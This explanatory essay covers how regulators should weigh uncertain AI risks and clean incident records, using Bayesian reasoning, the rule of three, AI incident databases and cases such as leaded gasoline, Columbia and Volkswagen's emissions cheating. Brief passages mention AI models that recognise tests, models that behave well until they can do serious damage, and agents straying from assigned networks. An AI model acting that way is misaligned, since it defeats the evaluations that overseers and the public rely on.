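The regulator doesn't need to find out what the company knows. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows keeps open the option of stopping, and in the model this never makes society worse off. But to set the cap, the regulator needs an estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful.

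### When the numbers are in doubt

Nobody can measure some of the probabilities in these calculations. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines proposals to slow down the most advanced AI enough to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe at about 1 percent or less, while delaying progress by no more than a year. Whether a regulator can do both depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

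In Gan's scenario, a company would need to devote all its computing power to safety research for at least 17 months to meet the limit on risk, and it would have at most 30 months to finish development. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The scenario also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. That figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate from data.

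Gan counts a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly advises assessors whose evidence leaves several credible possibilities to ask whether the same action would be justified under each. If experts put the yearly chance of the $10 billion disaster anywhere between 0.7 and 20 percent, the reporting duty pays for itself on every estimate, so the council can adopt it without deciding who is right. The $50 million rule does not pay for itself on the lowest estimates. If the range started at 0.1 percent, neither rule would pay for itself on every estimate.

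Very large losses cause a different problem, because a large enough possible loss can justify almost any rule, as with the one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a rule costing $1 trillion a year pays for itself when the chance of disaster is 2 percent. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great.

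Small chances should still count, since a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $100 million a year. But there should be evidence about the rule's effect as well as about the disaster. The calculation assumes that the rule halves the danger. When people understand a danger so poorly that they can only guess at its probability, they may not know whether a rule would reduce it or increase it, for instance by driving research to a country with weaker safeguards. With stakes this high, a small mistake about the rule's effect can matter more than the rule's entire cost.

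Jeffrey also discusses minimax, the method of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but he regards it as extremely pessimistic. It would favor almost any rule that removed the worst case, however unlikely that case was.

The people who supply the figures often care about the result. Companies usually know best what a rule would cost them, and if they persuade a council that the $50 million rule costs $100 million, the chance of disaster has to be twice as high to justify it. Campaigners can halve the required chance by doubling the estimated damage. Sunstein warns in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that some figures in a wide range may reflect the self-serving arguments of well-organized private groups, though he doesn't think this discredits cost-benefit analysis. Companies may also argue directly for a higher standard of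 proof, as in the tobacco debates. Casper and colleagues cite fossil fuels around 1985 as another case where calls for evidence-based policy were a strategy to delay regulation.

A council can often tell which figures are worth checking. If it puts the chance of the disaster at 0.8 percent, the reporting duty prevents $8 million of damage a year, which exceeds the cost of the duty whether that is $4 million or $6 million. An industry estimate of $40 million would change the decision. Since some states already have reporting laws, the council could ask companies what they spend to comply.

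## What an empty incident record shows

Besides the burden of a rule and the harm from a missed gap, a council needs to estimate *p*, the chance that the gap exists. Opponents of a rule often cite a clean record to argue that *p* is low. Suppose hospitals have used AI agents for a year with no reports of an agent taking down an appointment system. The developer concludes that existing controls work. A patients' group replies that the lack of reports is not evidence that the gap doesn't exist.

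That slogan is false as a general rule. A man who opens the fridge and sees no milk has strong evidence that there is none, but if he hasn't looked, he has no evidence either way. People say "no evidence" in both situations. The blog post *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* illustrates this ambiguity with Bigfoot, since explorers may have searched for it without finding it, or nobody may have searched. Before the council draws a conclusion from the hospitals' silence, it has to ask how likely it was to hear about an outage if one had happened.

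### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks traditionally count the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. It means inferring that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or the reverse. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in the 1990s that such inferences are often reasonable. If a railway timetable doesn't list a station, passengers can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because the timetable would list the stop if there were one. The inference is bad when there is no such reason to expect the missing evidence. A person who says that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them has only shifted the burden of proof to the listener.

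Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, analysed such arguments in terms of probability and concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended this to other supposed fallacies and argued that the strength of each depends on its content. For example, the argument "Nobody has seen this drug hurt anyone, so it is safe" is poor after a trial with five patients and fairly good after one with 50,000, although the wording is the same.

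The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed the same problem in 2009 using fossils. Failing to find a fossil of an intermediate species is evidence that the species never existed, but the evidence is usually slight, because so few animals fossilize that a species that did exist would probably have left nothing to find either.

However, if news of an outage would make the council more confident that there is a gap, then hearing no such news must make it less confident, though perhaps only very slightly. Eliezer Yudkowsky derives the general principle from probability theory in an essay on Read the Sequences.

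### How far silence lowers the chance of a gap

If 1,000 councils each face a proposal like this one, with a 30 percent chance that the gap is real, about 300 of them have a gap and 700 don't. If a real gap has an 80 percent chance of causing one incident during the year, about 240 of the 300 have an incident. How many of those councils hear about it depends on the detection probability, the chance that people notice an incident, recognize it for what it was and report it.

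If the detection probability is 0.9, 216 councils hear about their incident. Of the 784 that hear nothing, 84 have a gap, so a council that has heard nothing should lower its estimate from 30 percent to about 11 percent (84 ÷ 784). If the detection probability is 0.1, only 24 councils hear about their incident. Of the 976 that hear nothing, 276 have a gap, so the estimate falls only to about 28 percent.

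Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers. Let *q* be the chance that a real gap causes an incident and *d* the detection probability. After a silent period, the chance of a gap is

*p*(1 − *qd*) / [*p*(1 − *qd*) + (1 − *p*)].

The formula assumes that nobody reports an incident that never happened. The table keeps *p* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.8.

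| Detection probability | Chance of silence if there is a gap | Chance of a gap after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 8% |

Even perfect detection leaves an 8 percent chance of a gap, because one real gap in five causes no incident that year.

If the harm from each of the two possible mistakes implies a threshold of 15 percent, the council should add the rule when detection is poor and leave it out when detection is good. The developer and the patients' group could therefore disagree about the rule only because they disagree about detection, even if they agree on every other number. A developer that relies on a clean record also needs to explain how well incidents are detected.

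Poor detection doesn't help the patients' group much either. In the table, an empty record never raises the chance of a gap above the original 30 percent. If nobody was looking for incidents, the council's estimate stays at 30 percent, and supporters of the rule still need some other reason to think the gap is real.

Waiting for a longer record is a slow way to make up for poor detection. With a detection probability of 0.9, one year without a recorded incident brings the estimate down to 11 percent, but with a probability of 0.1 it would take about 15 such years. The agents would also have to stay the same for all 15 years.

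### The rule of three

People who disagree about AI will probably not accept the same starting figure of 30 percent. Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, that does not require a starting figure. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

To see where the 3 comes from, let *r* be the chance of an incident in each trial. The chance of no incident in *n* trials is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. At any higher rate, an empty record would be even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *r* the limit is close to 3/*n*.

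James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized the rule in a 1983 medical paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications or have not yet had a disaster themselves. After 60 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 5 percent, but a 5 percent rate might still be alarming.

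If 1,000 deployments of an AI agent have no recorded incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate is 0.3 percent. If people report only a tenth of incidents, that limit applies only to reported incidents, and the actual rate could be ten times higher, or 3 percent. As many as 30 of the 1,000 hospitals might then have had an unreported outage.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 1,000 hospitals belong to 50 chains, and each chain sets up its agent the same way in every hospital, a bad setting would probably affect a whole chain or none of it. The record is then closer to 50 trials than to 1,000, and the limit is about 6 percent.

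However, 3/*n* is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess, and some statisticians think people misuse it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people multiply such limits. Suppose an agent has not escaped in 100 trials and a hospital's backup system has not failed in another 100, so each limit is 3 percent. If both true rates were that high, the chance of two clean records would be only about 1 in 400, so multiplying the limits is far more cautious than the label "95 percent" suggests.

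*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using whatever people already know. If experience with similar agents amounts to about one incident in 5,000 deployments, another 1,000 deployments without an incident lower the estimate to one in 6,000, or 0.017 percent, far below the limit of 0.3 percent. This is sensible when the earlier agents really were similar. For a new kind of agent, the estimate would depend mostly on the choice of comparison, which the developer would probably suggest.

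### Rare catastrophes and the driving calculation

An empty incident record is least informative about very rare events. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they were safe. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, this would take about 12.5 years.

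That was the best case. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, researchers would need 8.8 billion miles of driving to measure that rate to within 20 percent, which would take the same fleet 400 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has driven almost that far. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The 275-million figure doesn't apply directly, because the record includes failures. According to Waymo, its cars were in 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been. This is strong evidence, but most of it comes from carrying passengers on public roads, so a regulator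 who had demanded it before the first ride would never have received it.

AI disasters are even harder to rule out from an empty record, because each year counts as only one trial. The $5 million reporting duty is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a disaster is at least 0.5 percent. By the rule of three, it would take about 600 years without a disaster to rule out a chance that high. Five years without one are almost no evidence of safety, since even at a 1 percent yearly chance, a five-year period would pass without a disaster 95 percent of the time.

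Less serious failures are much easier to study because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving could show whether self-driving cars injured people less often than human drivers did. Officials could similarly count how often AI agents leave their assigned networks, without waiting for one to shut down a hospital. Counting minor failures helps only if they have similar causes to serious ones, which is plausible for break-ins but less so for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious damage.

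### Why a clean record transfers badly to a new model

A developer may also cite last year's clean record in support of this year's model. Suppose an old agent ran in 1,000 hospitals without an incident and its successor will run in 50,000. If the true rate for both is one incident per 1,000 deployments, the old agent had a 37 percent chance of a clean record, and the new one will cause about 50 incidents.

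That example assumes that the new agent is no more dangerous than the old one. The old agent may have caused no break-ins because it wasn't capable of them, in which case nothing tested the hospital's defenses. A weak agent has a low *q*. If a real gap had only a 5 percent chance of causing an incident with the old agent, a year with no recorded incidents would lower the chance of a gap only from 30 to 29 percent, even with a detection probability of 0.9. The quiet years after GPT-2, which Casado cited, are weak evidence about today's agents for the same reason.

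People also change how they use AI. A hospital that trusted its agent with appointments might let the next version alter drug orders, and a clean record on appointments is very weak evidence that the agent can alter drug orders safely.

An analyst can still use the old record but give it less weight. If each old deployment counts as a tenth of a new one, 1,000 deployments with no recorded incidents count as 100, and the upper limit on the incident rate rises from 0.3 to 3 percent. The tenth is a guess, though a developer could defend a higher figure by showing that the old and new agents share the same safeguards and permissions.

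Records do sometimes hold up under new conditions. Waymo wrote in its analysis of driving through June 2026 that its safety performance remained robust as it expanded into more complex environments, including airports. In more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, its cars had 86 percent fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark. But Waymo expanded in stages and measured the results in each place. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the record is a weaker guide to how they would perform on, for example, an unmapped mountain road in snow.

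### What the AI databases collect

Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, and US regulators require it to report crashes. Nobody has comparable figures for chatbots and agents in general. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the two best-known public records of AI incidents depend mainly on the press.

The AI Incident Database lists events in which AI allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors sort it. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to classify groups of articles from a news service, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident).

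The difference in size between the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database is a poor measure of how many incidents each has found. The OECD monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article a week later may appear as a separate event. It also picks up articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but depends on what a small group of people happen to read. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70 percent of its incidents.

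*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media report, and almost all of those reports are in English. Journalists also prefer surprising or controversial stories, so they would probably cover the first time an AI agent shut down a hospital but might not cover the fortieth.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages. The hospital outage must first be detectable. Staff must then recognize that the agent caused it, when they might easily blame the network, and keep a record. Someone must pass that record to a journalist or another person who will report it. Finally, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If each stage had a 70 percent chance of success, only about 12 percent of incidents would get through all six, so the detection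 probability could be near 0.1 without a cover-up.

Some harms are more likely to be recorded than others. A fatal robotaxi crash is sudden and visible, and officials investigate it. A credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain neighborhoods may never make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot also rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. It found no child's own account in the records. An empty record is therefore much better evidence against fatal robotaxi crashes than against biased credit scores or children's dependence on chatbots.

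Publicity also affects which companies appear in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that these databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A small firm may have no entries because it is careful or because it gets little public attention.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compiles AI agent incidents from public disclosures, and its largest block of entries comes from one independent research site. The registry gives a malware campaign one record regardless of the number of victims, and people seldom disclose the occasions when a control worked. It also doesn't count the agents in use or the tasks they have performed, so there is no denominator for calculating a rate. Ten break-ins would be alarming among 1,000 agents but much less so among 10 million.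 The paper therefore warns that none of its counts estimates how common incidents are or how well controls work.

### How many incidents go missing

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what share of all AI incidents is detected. Police and insurers have reasons to record car crashes, yet Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 percent of injuries go unreported.

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate missing cases by comparing two lists. Suppose hospitals report 50 agent incidents and a separate survey of technicians finds 40, of which 20 are also on the hospitals' list. The hospitals reported half of the incidents in the survey, so they probably reported about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of 100. The method works only if the lists are independent. The two main AI incident databases draw on much of the same news, so comparing them would miss incidents that no journalist covered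 and make detection look better than it is.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often people in the United States turned to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published data on how often its models gave undesired responses. Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to other chatbots and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2025, while the AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries.

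The comparison exaggerates how much is missing. OpenAI measured the rate of undesired responses in especially challenging conversations, so applying it to all conversations about suicide probably makes the total too high. Most of these conversations also led to no known injury, so a database built on news stories could hardly list them. Some of the 12 entries cover many cases, and together the entries cover roughly 10,000 to 110,000. But even the higher figure is less than 3 percent of the estimated 4 million, and if that estimate were ten times too high, the database would still cover at most about a quarter of the cases. A count of news stories is therefore close to useless for measuring how often this kind of harm happens.

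### When reports rise

The opposite mistake is to treat a rise in reports as a rise in danger. If 100 incidents happen every year and the detection probability goes from 0.1 to 0.3, reports rise from 10 to 30 even though the danger hasn't changed. A new reporting law could have this effect, and so could a few scandals that make journalists look for more incidents.

In the chatbot case, incident counts rose much faster than the estimated number of harmful conversations. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, and those in a filtered sample from the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD sample, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. They estimated that the number of harmful conversations grew about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million.

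Meanwhile, the number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support had risen from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. If these estimates are right, a developer could correctly cite the drop as evidence that its safeguards were improving, and a critic could correctly point out that 1.6 million more conversations had gone badly than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning less harm per use but more use, with a probability of only 59 percent.

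Raw incident counts can also make companies that disclose more look less safe. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that companies with mature disclosure programs become more visible in its data. If a council treated each report as a mark against the company that made it, companies would have a reason to report less, which would make the record look better while making it less informative.

Attacks are harder to count than accidents because attackers don't announce what they are doing and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and could not tell whether the danger was rising or falling.

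## Checking whether anyone was looking

A council that can't quantify the detection probability can still learn a lot about it by asking five questions of anyone who says there is no evidence of harm.

- Who could have observed the harm? If an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointments overnight, the only trace may be in its log.
- Would they have recognized it? A clerk who finds appointments missing in the morning may blame a colleague.
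- Did they have a reason to report it, and a channel for doing so? The hospital's IT manager may know what happened but see no benefit in admitting it, or have nobody to tell.
- Was there a comparison group? Hospitals also lost appointments before they had agents. Without figures from that time, or from hospitals that still have no agents, nobody can tell whether losses have risen.
- Who controlled the data? If only the developer has the logs, outsiders can check only what it chooses to release.

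A bad answer to any of the first three questions can make detection very unlikely, even if the other answers are good. A comparison group matters most when the harm also has other causes, and control of the data matters most when whoever has it would lose money if the data showed harm.

### Leaded gasoline

American companies began selling gasoline with tetraethyl lead in 1923. The additive stopped engines from knocking, but it poisoned people who made it. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that five workers died at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and later that month the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether the product also endangered the public.

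Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents, promised the conference that the company would stop distributing leaded gasoline at once if anyone showed that it was "an actual danger to the public". Nriagu (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that the public health experts had little evidence to meet this demand, and that most of the data came from the companies or from government studies they had sponsored. A New York doctor unsuccessfully proposed the opposite burden, keeping the product off the market until somebody had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

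The conference asked for an expert committee. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled distribution and use. It also warned that wider use or longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and said the investigation must continue. The Public Health Service refused to pay for more research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry. Sales resumed that June. The committee's conclusion was fair on several months' evidence. The worse mistake was to leave the follow-up to companies that stood to lose their product if they found harm.

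The lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory, paid almost all of his salary and financed most of his research. Kehoe wrote that the laboratory was the only source of new information on health standards for lead. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes Yandell Henderson of Yale, who predicted in 1925 that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognize lead poisoning in someone who had inhaled the metal. Until the late 1960s, most researchers also lacked the means to measure small amounts of lead.

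Kehoe concluded from experiments on volunteers that the body usually gets rid of as much lead as it takes in. He regarded some lead in the body as normal, and as harmless below a certain level, which he put at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood for young children. But the people he studied, like nearly all Americans, had already absorbed lead from industry, so he had no real comparison group. He had measured how much lead was typical and treated that amount as safe.

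Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found a better comparison. While using lead isotopes to date the Earth in the 1950s, he had learned to keep lead from dust and equipment out of his samples. He and his colleagues then used the same methods on seawater and snow. *Getting the lead out* (2015) describes the snow they collected in the winter of 1962–63, at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen in northern California. The mix of lead isotopes in the snow matched that in air from Los Angeles, 500 miles away, and in gasoline from San Diego, but not that in prehistoric sediments off the California coast.

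In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as they naturally would. Later figures suggest his estimate was cautious. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimated pre-industrial level of 0.016 micrograms per deciliter of blood. A US survey in 1976–80 found that 99.8 percent of young children had more than 5, over 300 times the pre-industrial estimate. US officials now intervene when a child has 3.5.

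Patterson had measured people's exposure to lead but not whether it made them ill. In 1979, 54 years after the conference, the child psychiatrist Herbert Needleman showed that children with a lot of lead in their baby teeth had lower IQ scores than children with little. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because for much of that time nobody could measure small amounts of lead well. But independent researchers might have questioned the "normal" levels much sooner.

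Nriagu believes that the industry paid for research largely to create doubt. The case against the industry's monopoly on research doesn't depend on that motive, since honest researchers with the same volunteers could have made the same mistake. Lead's defenders also kept demanding proof after researchers had looked for harm. As late as 1975, one wrote that the search for a factual case against lead had produced "nothing of substance".

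By then American regulators had begun to ask who had produced the data. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the Environmental Protection Agency declined to base its first leaded gasoline rule on a 1972 National Research Council report because several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. Even so, lead was first removed from gasoline to protect catalytic converters rather than health. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* notes that lead ruined the converters, which new cars needed from 1975 to reduce other pollution. Needleman writes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that removing lead from gasoline took 60 years, compared with 2 years to introduce it.

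### The shuttle Columbia

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reconstructed what NASA's engineers and managers did in the 16 days between the launch and the breakup.

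Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They made three separate requests for pictures of the wing, which the military might have been able to take from the ground or from a satellite. The military started preparing, but NASA called it off within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them did. She never asked the engineers analyzing the strike. They took the cancellation as a final refusal of their own request, although managers had not meant it that way.

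NASA's engineers normally had to prove that a shuttle was safe, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that during this flight managers required them to prove that it was unsafe. Managers also wanted the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but didn't tell them how. So the engineers had to prove the danger before they could get the pictures that might have proved it. An AI developer puts outside researchers in much the same position if it refuses them access to its logs and then asks them to show that its agents cause harm.

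Managers relied on the record of 112 earlier flights, in which foam had never caused damage that threatened a shuttle's safety. Ham called this reasoning "lousy" in an email during the flight, but kept treating the foam as a maintenance problem.

The foam came from a ramp on the left side of the tank, and NASA had good enough pictures of that ramp for only 72 of the 113 flights, counting Columbia's last. They showed seven losses of foam, including Columbia's, and NASA had overlooked two of these until the board told it to go back through its old pictures. None of the six known losses before the final flight was disastrous. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 112 harmless flights put the upper limit on the risk at about 2.7 percent per flight. Six harmless losses put the limit at about 39 percent per loss, so they were weak evidence that losing foam was safe.

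Nobody had measured what a large piece of this foam would do to the front edge of a wing. In July 2003 investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a wing panel from another shuttle, at 777 feet per second. It made a hole of roughly 16 by 17 inches. The first known loss of foam from the ramp was in 1983, but nobody ran this test until after an accident 20 years later.

The engineers got it wrong too. Their computer model had predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles, but they discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. By January 27 they had agreed that there was no danger to the flight, though most of them still wanted pictures. According to Spaceflight Now's list of the board's findings, the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the foam's effect. Better monitoring would have helped, but so would a more careful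 look at the information NASA already had.

Another reason Ham didn't pursue the pictures was that she believed nothing could be done about any damage. After the accident, the board asked NASA to check this, and described a rescue by another shuttle that might have brought the crew home. People who assume they can't fix a problem have little reason to look for it, and then nobody finds out whether the assumption was right.

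### Diesel cars

Regulators in the United States and Europe allowed a diesel model to go on sale only after it passed a laboratory emissions test, so carmakers had results showing that their cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs. Few people had measured how much the same cars emitted on the road, and drivers had no way to tell.

By 2012, some European measurements suggested that emissions were higher in ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesels could be clean on real roads, so it paid West Virginia University to test cars sold in the United States. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the testers fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California.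 They drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 more kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and also tested two of the three in California's official laboratory.

One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet the standard outside a laboratory.

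Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the testers, reports that the tests ran from March to May 2013, the university sent in its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers confessed to California officials in September 2015. Software in the cars recognized the laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. Chu (2018), in *Emissions from most diesel cars in Europe greatly exceed laboratory testing levels*, reports that there were more than 11 million of these cars, with emissions up to 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen had sold such cars in the United States since the 2009 model year, about six years before the confession.

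The study that exposed it cost about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Any regulator could have afforded that. The most likely reason none had done it sooner is that they already had a test and the cars were passing it.

The problem went well beyond Volkswagen. ICCT (2014) measured a group of Europe's newest diesels on the road. They emitted 7.1 times the limit on average. The best car just met the limit, and the worst emitted 25.4 times as much. Some of these carmakers may not have broken the law, because Europe's laboratory test covered a narrow range of driving conditions. A car could legitimately pass it and still pollute heavily outside that range.

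AI models that recognize tests cause the same problem. Comparing test results with ordinary driving exposed Volkswagen, but developers hold most of the records of how AI models behave in ordinary use.

### Mobile phones and cancer registries

Some claims of "no evidence of harm" are credible. Mobile phones give off radio waves next to the head, and since the 1990s many people have worried that they cause brain tumors. Because billions of people use the phones, even a modest risk could mean many deaths.

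Here the five questions have good answers. A person with a brain tumor nearly always sees a doctor eventually, and the doctor can usually identify it from a scan or a tissue sample. In the United States and many other countries, the law requires hospitals or doctors to report the case to a cancer registry. Public bodies run most registries, so phone companies don't control the data. Many of the records start before mobile phones were common, so researchers can compare tumor rates before and after. Registries count tumors whatever their cause, so nobody has to suspect that a phone caused a particular tumor for it to be recorded.

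*Bioelectromagnetics Research within an Australian Context* argues that if phones greatly raised the risk of brain tumors within 10 to 15 years of regular use, more people would be getting them by now. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use*, a 2025 study, found that brain cancer rates in the United States were stable from 2000 to 2021 while phone use grew enormously. It concluded that phones were not a factor, even in the parts of the brain that absorb the most energy from them.

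Studies that ask patients about their phone use have been less clear. The largest, Interphone, found no overall increase in risk, but it found 40 percent more gliomas, a common type of brain tumor, among the people who reported the most time on calls. The researchers thought bias was the likely explanation. Someone with a tumor may search their memory for a cause and overestimate their phone use. Two large studies that followed people over time, and so didn't have this problem, found no increased risk. In 2024, Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies for the World Health Organization and concluded with moderate certainty that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

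A few researchers disagree. *Increasing Rates of Brain Tumours in the Swedish National Inpatient Register* argues that registry trends are weaker evidence than studies of individual patients, because registries don't record who used a phone. Hardell and Carlberg (2017), in *Mobile phones, cordless phones and rates of brain tumors*, found that brain tumors of unknown type in Swedish hospital records rose by about 4 percent a year between 2007 and 2015. In the country's cancer registry, brain tumors rose by half a percent a year or less.

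The difference might mean that the registry misses cases. But Hardell and Carlberg also note that doctors with good scanners no longer always need a tissue sample, so they may record more tumors as "unknown" even if no more people are falling ill. Other researchers reported a rise in one aggressive brain cancer in England, but they write in *Authors' Comment on "Brain Tumours"* that their article does not focus on any particular cause.

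The objection about registries holds when the risk is small. Suppose 90 percent of adults use a phone regularly. If phones raised the risk of glioma by 40 percent for all of them, gliomas would rise by 36 percent (0.9 × 0.4), which would be hard to miss in a registry. If only the heaviest tenth of users faced the extra risk, gliomas would rise by less than 4 percent. In the Nordic countries, gliomas in men were already increasing by about 0.4 percent a year between 1979 and 2008, so an extra 4 percent spread over a decade would be hard to pick out.

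The stable tumor rates are therefore strong evidence against a large risk to ordinary users, but weak evidence against a small risk to the heaviest users. They are also weak evidence about tumors that take 40 years to develop, because few people have used a mobile phone for that long. Even with excellent monitoring, the lack of an increase became meaningful evidence only after about two decades of heavy phone use.

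Officials could monitor AI agents in a similar way. They could count every hospital outage, whatever the cause, and compare hospitals that use agents with hospitals that don't. Staff would not need to recognize that an agent was responsible. Hospitals that adopt agents early may also have newer computers or better technicians, so the comparison would need to account for those differences.

### The failures people remember

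Leaded gasoline, Columbia and Volkswagen are famous because somebody turned out to be wrong. Hardly anyone writes a history of a product that officials correctly called harmless. Suppose officials declare 1,000 products free of any sign of harm and are wrong about 50. If historians write about 20 of the wrong declarations and 5 of the right ones, 80 percent of the declarations in the history books will be wrong, compared with 5 percent of all the declarations officials made.

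The disasters therefore show that this mistake happens and how it happens, but not how often. A council would also be wrong to raise its estimate of the danger from AI agents because of leaded gasoline. Mobile phones are an unrepresentative case too, since most harmless products never become controversial enough for anyone to study them for 20 years.

Hindsight also makes past decisions look more reckless than they were. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the decisions could be described this way only in hindsight, because each had seemed correct to managers at the time. On each of the 112 flights before Columbia's last, anyone who predicted that foam would not destroy the shuttle was right.

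The board found a selection problem in its own data. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the left ramp happened on Columbia's flights, and at first NASA seemed to have missed an obvious pattern. The board then noticed that Columbia had carried a suitable camera for longer than most of the other shuttles. NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights, but from only 47 of the other shuttles' 85 flights. The board concluded that the pattern probably came from this difference in camera coverage.

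That explains a good part of it. If every flight was equally likely to lose foam, the chance of Columbia having at least five of the seven losses is about 1 percent counting all flights, and about 5 percent counting only those with pictures. A 5 percent coincidence is still a little surprising, so the cameras may not fully explain the pattern.

Some researchers have tried to count the opposite mistake, in which officials act against a danger that isn't real. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and judged that only four clearly were. The study is a useful check on the critics, but it doesn't give a rate of false alarms either, because it covered only cases that critics had raised and the evidence for some of them was still unclear.

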